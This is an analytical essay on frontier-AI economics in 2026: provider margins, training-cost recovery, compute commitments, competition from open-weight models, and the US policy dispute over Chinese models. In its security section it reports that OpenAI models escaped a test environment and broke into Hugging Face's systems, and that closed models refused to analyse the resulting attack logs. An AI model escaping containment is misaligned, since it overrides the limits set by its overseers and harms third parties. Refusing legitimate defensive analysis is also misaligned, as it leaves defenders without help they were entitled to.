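The highest figure, 85%, is in the headline of a newsletter by Palazzolo, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. It isn't clear which margin this is. It could be an inference margin, if only about 30% of compute served paying customers, or the margin on one part of the business. It can't be the operating margin, which was 8% in the company's best quarter, or the share of revenue left after all compute costs. DeepSeek's theoretical margin of 84.5% in 2025 suggests that such a figure is possible for inference alone. Until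 the 85% is defined, it shouldn't be compared directly with the 40% for 2025.

### OpenAI's different customers

OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 look much worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Its net loss was $60.4 billion.

Part of the difference comes from who the customers are. InterCapital estimates that businesses provide about 85% of Anthropic's revenue and describes OpenAI's mix as the reverse, with most of it coming from consumers. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and OpenAI still needs chips to serve those who don't pay.

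Cheaper inference therefore affects OpenAI's and Anthropic's profits differently. When the cost of answering a free user halves, OpenAI keeps the whole saving because it has no price to cut. It also keeps the saving on a $20 subscription, as long as the subscriber doesn't use more. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from pay-as-you-go use, where a rival's price cut can force it to lower its own prices and lose the saving.

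Training also costs OpenAI more than Anthropic. Leaked internal projections, which Galileo Research attributes to the Wall Street Journal, show Anthropic's training costs peaking at about $30 billion and OpenAI's reaching $121 billion in 2028. The projections are old, and both companies' plans have changed a great deal since, but a fourfold difference is hard to offset with a slightly better margin on each token.

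### Earning back the cost of a model

A developer can charge most for a model while no open-weight substitute exists. As a first approximation, it recovers the training cost if

monthly revenue × inference margin × months of lead ≥ training cost

If a model costs $5 billion to train and brings in $1.5 billion a month at an inference margin of 60%, it earns $0.9 billion a month towards its training cost.

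| Lead | Earned during the lead | After paying for training | Monthly revenue needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $10.8 billion | +$5.8 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 6 months | $5.4 billion | +$0.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 3 months | $2.7 billion | −$2.3 billion | $2.8 billion |

A model that is a very good investment with a twelve-month lead is a failure with a three-month lead. Slow adoption makes this worse. If sales build up evenly over the first three months, the three-month lead earns only $1.35 billion, a seventh of what the twelve-month lead earns.

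Measured lags are closer to those at the bottom of the table than to those at the top. An open-weight model matched Claude Fable 5.1's general ability in about two months, though the lag in cybersecurity is closer to six months. PitchBook assumed that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, which now looks too long.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, since a model's profits don't end the day someone publishes a substitute. If the developer has a three-month lead and sells the model for a year, it breaks even by keeping 28% of its earlier monthly profit for the other nine months. If it replaces the model after six months, it has to keep 85% of that profit for the remaining three months to break even.

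The shorter life is probably more realistic. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Most customers who leave an old Claude model move to a newer one, so Anthropic keeps their business but has to pay to train the newer model. A company that replaces its models twice a year has about six months to recover the training cost of each one, even without open-weight competition. Some of the spending carries over, because the company can use a flagship to train cheaper models and reuse its training data for the next flagship.

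Anthropic seems to have recovered its training costs quickly. In the first half of 2026 it had $7.3 billion left after paying for all its compute, including the training of new models. That is nearly twice its estimated training costs for 2025, although it still had to cover staff and other expenses. It recovered the costs quickly because sales volume grew, with revenue more than doubling between the first quarter and the second. If sales had stayed constant, the same models would have fallen far short of recovering their training costs in that time.

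### Paying for chips years ahead

Anthropic has also promised to buy computing capacity. Published totals range from about $440 billion to almost $900 billion, depending on what they include.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $441 billion | The 70% of seven contracts, worth $630 billion together, that Anthropic can't cancel |
| About $800 billion | A reading of the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total in November, including short-term deals and leases that have not begun |
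| $681.6 billion | The November total without deals that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions |
| $447.5 billion | The part of the November total that falls before 2031 |

The $441 billion is Tully's calculation in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), and the figure of roughly $800 billion comes from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The October filing had left the total blank (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The commitment to Google grew by $6.8 billion between the two filings, which explains little of the remaining gap. Most of the gap probably consists of short-term deals and leases that haven't begun. The $441 billion and the $447.5 billion are close only by coincidence, since one covers what Anthropic can't cancel and the other what it expects to incur by the end of 2030.

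Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, about $213.8 billion depends on conditions or can be ended by Anthropic, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). The $895.4 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic has about $69.8 billion in payments due in the twelve months after September 2026. To keep earning $1.72 per dollar of compute, it would need about $120 billion of revenue in that year. Sacra estimated its annualised revenue at $80 billion at the end of October. Anthropic could reach $120 billion if sales keep growing at roughly the third quarter's pace. The comparison is rough, because some of the payments will buy equipment that lasts for years.

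Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less with it than it has committed to spend on compute. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that margins would come under heavy pressure if demand slowed, since customers can leave at any time.

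Fixed contracts also change how much a provider gains from cheaper serving. Suppose a provider earns $250 on chips that cost $100. New software then doubles the number of tokens each chip produces, and competition halves the price per token.

| Tokens sold | Revenue | Chip bill and margin, renting as needed | Chip bill and margin, fixed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | $125 | $50, 60% | $100, 20% |
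| 1.5 times | $187.50 | $75, 60% | $100, 47% |
| Twice | $250 | $100, 60% | $100, 60% |

A provider that rents chips as needed keeps its 60% margin however much it sells. A provider with a fixed contract keeps that margin only if it sells twice as many tokens. If prices fall faster than volume grows, better software doesn't help the provider with the fixed contract, because it has already paid for the chips.

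Anthropic has some protection against this. InterCapital reports that either side can leave the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, and Anthropic can use idle chips to train models. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together these sums would pay for about half of its commitments through 2030, without counting any profit.

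### Margins rose while open-weight use surged

Evidence from 2026 suggests that open-weight models are not destroying proprietary providers' margins. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway more than doubled between April and June. That quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit and earned $2.08 in revenue per dollar of compute, up from about $0.40 in early 2025.

The third-quarter setback is also weak evidence against proprietary providers, because Anthropic's use of expensive short-term compute suggests that demand exceeded its plans. Scarce chips also make it harder for hosting companies to undercut Claude, since many of these companies rent their chips by the hour. Anthropic expects its dedicated data centres to replace the short-term capacity at lower cost, which would improve its margin even if prices didn't change.

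Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz blames a period when its models compared badly with rivals', particularly OpenAI's Astra, and mentions claims that summer is a slow season. Neither explanation involves open-weight models. But rising margins don't prove that open-weight models did no harm, since margins might have risen further without them. Anthropic is also the proprietary company that customers have been most willing to pay. Google's accounts would be a better place to look for damage, since it lost tokens on Vercel's gateway in July.

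The shortage may not last, given how much capacity Anthropic alone has ordered. Once chips are plentiful, hosts can cut their prices again, while Anthropic's payments will continue into the 2040s. According to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), investors have reportedly seen a company projection, made before the IPO filing, in which Anthropic's gross margin rises from roughly 50% in mid-2026 to 77% by 2028. Serving costs would have to fall much faster than prices for that to happen.

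Rolfes thinks that the cheapest models sell below cost and that private lenders cover the difference. If the lenders withdrew, prices at the bottom of the market would rise and proprietary providers could charge more. But efficient sellers such as DeepSeek don't seem to need the subsidy, so a withdrawal would probably drive out weaker sellers without making open-weight models expensive.

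## What proprietary providers can rely on besides a better model

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, argued in an internal document that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning an advantage that rivals cannot quickly copy and that lets a company keep prices above cost. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named Sernau as the author.

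Sernau was writing a month after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked. Hobbyists were already improving it on laptops, and one university team had trained a chatbot from it for $300. Sernau predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good, that small models which many people could cheaply work on would improve faster than very large ones, and that open alternatives would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI. Sernau advised Google to publish small models and own the platform that others built on, as it had with Chrome and Android.

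Sernau was right that a lead in model quality would not last, since open-weight models now follow within months. But Sernau was wrong to expect the best work to happen below 20 billion parameters, as Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Well-funded companies build the leading open-weight models, not hobbyists. Customers have moved much of their routine work to cheap models, as Sernau expected, but they still paid Anthropic $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Some of that money may depend on advantages other than the model.

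### Products built around the model

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads a company's code, edits files, runs tests and submits changes for review. If a company builds its release process and compliance checks around the agent, it has to redo that work to switch to another agent. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, credits Anthropic's growth to Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for office work. In June, Rolfes put Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54%.

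Other companies quickly copied the product. Claude Code came out in February 2025 and OpenAI's first version of Codex followed in April, according to Sacra. Open-weight developers don't need a product of their own, because application companies can supply one. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

A provider can favour its own product through pricing. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, as Parekh recounts. But a provider that sells its own products also competes with its customers. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal.

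Personal agents, which work across a user's files and accounts, could be harder to leave because they accumulate a memory of the user. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this effect can grow even while tokens get cheaper. The Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to tools, makes leaving easier. The July swing from Google to DeepSeek among personal assistants on Vercel's gateway suggests that developers who build their own assistants can switch models, so memory ties users to whoever runs the agent. Memory therefore helps OpenAI and Anthropic only when people use those companies' own agents.

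### Consumer reach and habit

Most people don't choose an assistant by its benchmark scores. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. Google can also put Gemini into Search, Android and Chrome, where people will come across it without searching for an assistant.

*Beyond Benchmarks: How Users Evaluate AI Chat Assistants*, a small 2026 survey, found that most people start with ChatGPT. Only 12 of its 139 ChatGPT users had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 14 of 45 Claude users. But 82% of active users used at least two assistants, so the habit of using one doesn't keep most people from using others.

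Paying customers seem less attached. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of American card payments by Egan, Russel, Shi and Yao, who found that subscribers often switch or cancel. Only 2.9% of the consumers in their data paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI for AI in April 2026. A wide reach therefore brings in many users who cost money to serve and few who pay.

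OpenAI's large audience protects it much better from Moonshot than from Meta or Google. A developer such as Moonshot would struggle to reach a billion people, but a company that already does can offer them any model it likes. Dubach gives the example of Meta putting its open-weight Llama into Instagram and WhatsApp.

### Contracts, security and legal accountability

Before a large company uses a model on its own data, its lawyers and security staff have to approve the supplier, so an approved supplier has an advantage over a cheaper one that hasn't been approved. Buying through Amazon, Google or Microsoft is easier still, because the contract already exists. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through those three companies' marketplaces, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026).

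Much of this advantage belongs to the cloud companies, which can sell rival models under the same contract. Google's cloud service hosts Kimi, for example. Hosting companies can also match the security terms. Sacra reports that Fireworks offers Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and keeps none of the customer's data. Mowshowitz lists data-retention issues with Claude Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter.

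Proprietary providers may also accept less legal responsibility than customers assume. An old version of Anthropic's commercial terms, from 2024 or earlier, made customers responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suited their purpose. A company that wants the provider to take responsibility for wrong results would need to negotiate additional terms.

### Usage data

A provider can see which answers users accept, which they correct and where an agent gets stuck. In principle it can train its next model on those signals, and a provider with more users would then improve its models faster. There is little public evidence of how much this helps. Many of the most valuable customers also limit what data a provider may keep, and it can't train on data from those that require zero data retention.

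Application companies collect similar data. Cursor sees how programmers respond to its suggestions and can train an open-weight model on those responses. AT&T already tunes open models on its own data.

Selling access also lets rivals train their own models on a provider's outputs, which is called distillation. Fried reports that customers who broke Anthropic's policies or terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts think much of that came from distillation, though the category also covers other violations.

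### Reserved computing capacity

When chips are scarce, a company that reserved them early can serve customers whom others have to turn away. A company that has not reserved enough may have to buy expensive short-term compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

A signed contract doesn't guarantee a working data centre. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes distinguishes capacity that a company has contracted from capacity that has power, permits and a connection. If a project runs late, Anthropic has to limit use, delay new customers or buy more expensive compute elsewhere. Anthropic also gets some of its capacity from a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which sells the Grok models. Fried reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could reach $3.1 billion a month, and that SpaceX can end the deal at short notice.

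Open-weight developers can't reserve chips on this scale, but they don't need to serve every customer, because hosting companies also run their models. The cloud companies have the strongest position, since they own the capacity and can rent it to either side. Reserved capacity gives Anthropic an advantage only while demand is strong enough to fill it.

### The pace of new releases

Nicolas (2026) argues in *The moat is moot* that a provider doesn't have to defend any one model if it replaces each before rivals catch up. By Nicolas's count, Anthropic and OpenAI have a median release cycle of eight weeks, while open-weight models take three or four months to match a release.

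Customers move quickly to new versions. Menlo Ventures found that within a month of Claude 4's release in 2025, 45% of Anthropic's users were on Claude 4 Sonnet, while the share using Sonnet 3.5 had dropped from 83% to 16%. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds the same pattern on OpenRouter, where old versions lose share because applications replace them, not because the applications lose customers.

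The margin for error is smaller than Nicolas's figures suggest. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, only eight days more than eight weeks. Open-weight developers also release models often. DeepSeek, for example, published three Flash models between April and September. But open-weight developers can't easily match the spending on training that lets a proprietary company reach a new level first.

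### How hard it is to leave

Dubach says changing models takes "two lines of code". Most providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, and free software such as LiteLLM connects to more than 100 of them. Contracts rarely prevent switching either. Kahn noted that many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice.

Some customers have switched providers or split work between them. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Parekh, citing The Information, reports that the software company Rippling moved its coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI, which was also offering discounts to Replit, DataCamp and an American bank. The legal software company Harvey sends tasks to GLM-5.2 first and uses Claude Fable 5 for the hard ones, according to 金融界's *开源模型逼AI巨头打补贴战，OpenAI和Anthropic高估值承压*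 (2026).

Providers also subsidise usage to keep customers. Pylon, which sells customer-service software, received free tokens worth about $1.6 million from one supplier in the first seven months of 2026, and another offered it months of unlimited free use. 凤凰网's *AI大厂，打起了"Token奶茶大战"* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal for Pylon's figures, adds that OpenAI offered start-ups in the Y Combinator programme tokens worth up to $2 million each in return for shares.

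Analysts and investors report that business customers rarely leave. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites a 2025 survey by Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, in which 11% of enterprise teams had changed provider in a year. Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending that year and OpenAI 27%. a16z, which The Decoder notes is an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and put OpenAI's share at about 56%. The samples differ, but each investor ranked the company it had invested in first.

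Rolfes argued in June that customers paying Anthropic over $1 million a year would stay because Claude Code is so deeply embedded in their work. PitchBook, which sells research to investors, says that its score for Anthropic's moat assumes that customers are staying. Anthropic's filing later reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that its customers of a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total. This is strong evidence of growing demand but weak evidence that customers are staying. For example, if ten customers had spent the same amount, retention would still be 900% if nine of them left and the tenth spent 90 times as much.

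A company that switches models has to redo the prompts, integrations and internal tests it tuned to the old one. Suppose this costs $200,000 and the new model does the job equally well.

| Yearly bill | Months to recover the cost, open-weight model at an eighth of the price | Months to recover the cost, proprietary rival at a 30% discount |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 27 | 80 |
| $1 million | 2.7 | 8 |
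| $10 million | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The biggest customers have the most to gain from leaving, unless the cost of moving grows with the bill. If a $10 million customer had to spend $2 million on moving, for example, the last row would be the same as the one above it. An eight-month payback is also unattractive when the original provider may release a better or cheaper model within two months. Small customers can stay for years because moving isn't worth the trouble.

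The financial markets paper cites proprietary models' share of OpenRouter's tokens, about 80% in mid-2025 despite their higher prices, as evidence of switching costs. By late November 2026 that share had fallen to 22%. OpenRouter's customers either were never very attached to proprietary models or became less attached once open-weight models could run agents.

Anthropic is trying to use contracts to make it harder for customers to leave. Kahn reports that it offers lower token prices to companies that accept multi-year deals with fixed minimum spending. So far the effect is limited. At the end of September, the future revenue it had under contract was less than what it earned in the third quarter alone.

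### Commodity or renewable lead

Dubach expects models to become a commodity, with the profits going to applications and cloud companies, and compares the market to American steel. Small, low-cost mills entered that market in the 1960s with rebar, the lowest grade, and the large producers gave it up to concentrate on better products. The small mills then moved up one grade at a time until the large producers had no higher grade to move to. Amazon's cloud business has stayed very profitable through 134 price cuts because its customers find it hard to switch, but Dubach doubts that a model provider can achieve the same.

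The steep price cuts at the cheap end of the market fit this account, but Anthropic's margins do not. According to Nicolas, the company's amended filing shows $4.8 billion in cost of revenue for the first nine months of 2026, for a gross margin of 85%. One analyst who also counted cloud partners' fees and compute for free users as costs put the margin at about 65%, which is still very high for a commodity seller.

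Application companies have not clearly gained at the model companies' expense. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Figma and Workday are discounting their AI products. Amazon and Microsoft are too, although they also earn money from Anthropic's sales and the compute it uses. Someone who thinks models are becoming commodities could reply that chips were scarce in 2026 and that the comparable change in steel took about two decades.

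Nicolas accepts that any single model becomes a commodity but argues that a company can renew its lead by continuing to release the best model. The evidence is the premium customers pay on OpenRouter, where a proprietary token cost 4.3 times as much as an open-weight one in January and 6.2 times as much in October.

That ratio can rise even if no one values proprietary models more. If a company sells equal amounts of a $0.20 model and a $1.00 model, its average price is $0.60. When customers of the cheaper model leave for open weights, the average rises to $1.00, though neither price has changed. The premium in dollars shrank from $0.93 per million tokens in January to $0.44 in October.

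Staying ahead is also expensive, and gross margin excludes the cost of training. Anthropic spent 57% of its revenue on compute of all kinds over the nine months, and it made an operating loss after donation charges.

The third quarter is even harder to reconcile with this view, because the lead seems to have moved to OpenAI and Anthropic's growth slowed. Anthropic's revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so its products and contracts, or simply the growth of the whole market, supported its sales during a weak period. Michael Levine, finance chief of the crypto company Fireblocks, said in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet on AI because "someone can jump over everybody else".

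## Who pays for open-weight models, and whether they will keep coming

Customers can leave a proprietary provider for an open-weight model only if someone has trained and published a good one. Downloads are free, so developers have to recover the cost of training some other way. Companies with very different businesses have found reasons to pay, but several became less generous in 2026.

### Why publishing a model rarely pays for it

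Suppose a developer spends $200 million training a model, expects to sell 100 trillion tokens over six months and pays $1 per million tokens to serve them. It has to charge $3 per million to recover the training cost. A hosting company with the same serving cost can download the weights and charge $1.20. If the developer matches that price and keeps every customer, it earns $20 million above its serving costs, a tenth of what it spent on training.

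Some hosts do undercut developers, and one sold input on V4.1 Flash for less than half of DeepSeek's peak-hour price.

A developer can sell without competition for a while by delaying the release of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It waited about eight days to release the weights of K3.1 Pro in the autumn. In the example above, if sales were even over the six months, 11 days at $3 would bring in about $12 million towards the training bill. A rush of customers at launch would make the delay worth more, but recovering the $200 million this way would take the full six months.

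### Companies that gain when models are cheap

Nvidia sells chips to open-weight and proprietary developers alike, so it benefits from almost anything that increases AI use. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, argued in July that free AI is good for chips and data centres, as 心怡 reports. Huang resigned on 12 November, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026), but Nvidia still has an interest in cheap models.

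Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that published its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. If Nvidia kept 70 cents of each extra dollar of chip sales, about $1.1 billion in extra sales would recover the investment. Anthropic alone spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter. Nvidia could therefore justify the investment even if Reflection never made a profit.

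Cloud companies have a similar motive, because customers who get a model for free still have to rent chips to run it. Amazon published Ergo and also earns money from Anthropic's sales, so it gains whether its customers choose open or proprietary models. But rival clouds can host a published model too, which may be why Alibaba, which has published many of its Qwen models, increasingly releases new ones first on its own API, and some versions only there, as Alderson points out.

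In October Meta released Muse Wonder, a paid, proprietary frontier model, and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience thinks that Meta makes no money directly from either, since it has no cloud business or corporate sales force, and that the free model will be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs for the paid one. Meta can afford this because it makes its money from advertising, but its policy changes easily. Only months earlier, it had kept the weights of the original Muse Spark private.

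DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable business to pay for their models. Publishing weights makes them known abroad, and some developers who try a model then buy access from the company that made it. Customers who won't send data to China can use an American host. Revenue is still small. 心怡 puts Moonshot's annualised revenue at about $300 million and Z.ai's yearly revenue at 724 million yuan (roughly $100 million). Investors therefore have to believe that wide reach will lead to profit later.

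Money may not be the only motive. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described open source as more of a cultural act than a commercial one. Alderson suspects that the Chinese state subsidises these developers, perhaps heavily, but gives no figures. A developer short of chips also loses fewer sales by publishing its models, because other hosts serve some customers it couldn't have served itself.

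### Higher prices and stricter terms

Chinese developers raised some prices sharply in 2026. According to 心怡, Z.ai increased its API prices by 67% to 100% when it released GLM-5 in February, and DeepSeek doubled the price of its flagship at peak hours in July. Moonshot had once cut the price of an older model from 60 yuan per million tokens to 10 yuan for input and 30 yuan for output. It then launched K3 at $3 for input and $15 for output, which matches Claude Sonnet's standard prices and is 40% below Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

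In July, the investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that the median open-weight frontier model cost only about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a mix of 90% input and 10% output tokens. The comparison is rough because Tunguz counted Muse Spark as open, although Meta had not published its weights. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 90% less than GPT-5.2. Open-weight models had split into expensive and cheap tiers, much as proprietary models had.

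These increases are weak evidence that the developers are in financial trouble. A company can double its prices only if enough customers will pay, and DeepSeek's peak prices suggest that it had more demand than its chips could serve. DeepSeek also lowered its off-peak input price from $0.22 to $0.15 when V4.1 Flash replaced V4 Flash in September. Once a model's weights are public, customers can buy from the cheapest good host, so that host's price, rather than the developer's, limits what proprietary providers can charge.

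Licences matter more, because they can bind hosts and application companies. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. This is somewhat embarrassing for a large company and may lose it customers, but the clause charges no fee. A per-token fee for hosts would raise the price limit directly. Mistral, a French developer, has put varying conditions on commercial use, while DeepSeek's licences have become more permissive.

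Alderson thinks the greater danger is that developers stop publishing their best models. Training is getting more expensive, so only a few companies may be able to afford it, and the Chinese government, which has merged its rail and nuclear companies, could merge its AI laboratories too. If the remaining developers all kept their weights private, proprietary providers could charge prices much closer to what the models are worth to customers. Meta's October release, which came after Alderson wrote this, weakens the case.

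### Fewer firms can host the largest models

A published model limits prices only if enough companies can run it. The table compares the memory that each model's weights alone need, at 4 bits per parameter, with the 1,128 gigabytes in a server of eight Nvidia H200 chips.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Fits on one server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | No |
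| Qwen 3.8 | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | No |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 975 billion | 488 GB | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion | 408 GB | Yes |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 501 billion | 251 GB | Yes |

At $2 per chip-hour, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends as a minimum for K3 cost $3,072 a day, or about $1.1 million a year, whether or not customers come. A single eight-chip server costs $384 a day, so a small host can try out Beam cheaply, but it has to be confident of steady demand before it offers K3. Companies that already have many customers, such as Google and Fireworks, can offer Kimi models without much risk, but price competition is weaker when only a few firms of that size take part.

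Expensive borrowing raises costs for every host that rents its chips. Yields on some bonds issued by CoreWeave, which buys chips with borrowed money and rents them out, rose above 15% in October, according to Patience. A four-year loan repaid in equal yearly instalments costs 30% of the sum borrowed each year at 8% interest, and 35% at 15%. The chip owner would have to earn about 16% more per hour to cover the higher repayments. Patience doesn't think CoreWeave is in trouble, and its competitor Lambda obtained a $1 billion chip loan with an investment-grade rating, so lenders are still financing the business.

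The supply of hosts and models grew in 2026 despite these costs. V4.1 Flash had 31 providers within four weeks. American companies also published more models, with four of the five largest contributions (Inkling, Muse Spark Open, Beam and Ergo) coming between July and early December. The American models' weakness is quality. Even Ergo's lag behind the strongest proprietary model was almost twice as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

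### The dispute in Washington

In 2025, the Trump administration considered several ways to restrict Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department discussed putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared the plans would stifle innovation stopped them, but the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived them.

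Within a week, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. One OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. OpenAI replied that Chinese progress was no argument against openness, and called for a national framework to evaluate models and manage risks. On 23 July, when reporters asked OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman about a ban, he said that "having more models is a good thing" but did not oppose one outright, according to Fortune (2026).

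Huang published an open letter the next day. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asked the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and by 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, though Anthropic had not.

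Nearly 200 American start-ups also wrote to the Trump administration, asking for targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions (The Standard, *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*, citing Politico). They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

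Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban, and that banning Chinese weights for American businesses would protect American AI companies without stopping criminals or the Chinese army. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His denial is in some tension with an anonymous source's statement in the Axios account that leading laboratories or their allies brought ideas for a ban to the administration every three to five months, though the source did not name the laboratories.

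### Security and self-interest

The security argument rests on the fact that nobody can recall published weights, and users can strip out the safeguards, whereas a company that discovers a dangerous use of its proprietary model can block it or withdraw the model. The open letter's signatories accept this. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks from public Firefox fixes, which shows that the dangerous abilities exist. Amodei adds that attackers may have a lasting advantage in biology, where a defence can take years to build.

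Supporters of open weights answer that defenders need capable models too. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models. Commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs for security reasons, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Open weights helped a defender in this case, but one incident can't show whether they help attackers more than defenders.

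Dependence on China is a separate concern. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the commerce secretary that defence contractors use Cursor, whose coding agent is based on a Kimi model. His letter cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. A hidden flaw in one of those models could therefore affect a lot of software.

Commercial interest predicts most companies' positions well. OpenAI and Anthropic sell what open-weight developers give away, while Nvidia and Microsoft earn more when cheap models increase demand for computing. The start-ups that petitioned want to keep their costs down. But a company can profit from a policy and still be right about the risk. Amodei's proposals would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, yet he rejected the ban that would have protected Anthropic most directly at home. OpenAI's signature is harder to interpret, since the letter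 doesn't mention China and signing it had little downside for the company.

### What the government has done

The administration first distinguished open-weight models from alleged theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations over covert distillation, while other officials defended open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In August the White House gave companies a voluntary testing framework that excludes American open-weight models, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua. An open model could still face review if it is a large advance in ability.

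By mid-October the government had not banned any Chinese weights from the commercial market, but members of Congress were proposing narrower limits. According to Zhou, the China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would apply similar rules to the Defense Department, including to models fine-tuned, distilled or quantised from Chinese ones. An American software company might then drop Chinese models for all its customers to avoid maintaining two versions of its product.

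The Commerce Department acted on chips instead. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that its November rule against remote use of American chips restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. The rule targets a stage the government can still control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

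### What a ban would do to prices

A ban on American companies using Chinese weights would hit heavy users of cheap models first. In August, Chinese models accounted for 56% of the tokens Vercel's customers used and 14% of their spending. Moving all that work to proprietary models at the average proprietary price would have almost doubled the customers' total bill. The actual increase would be smaller, since many would choose OpenAI's Luna or an American open-weight model.

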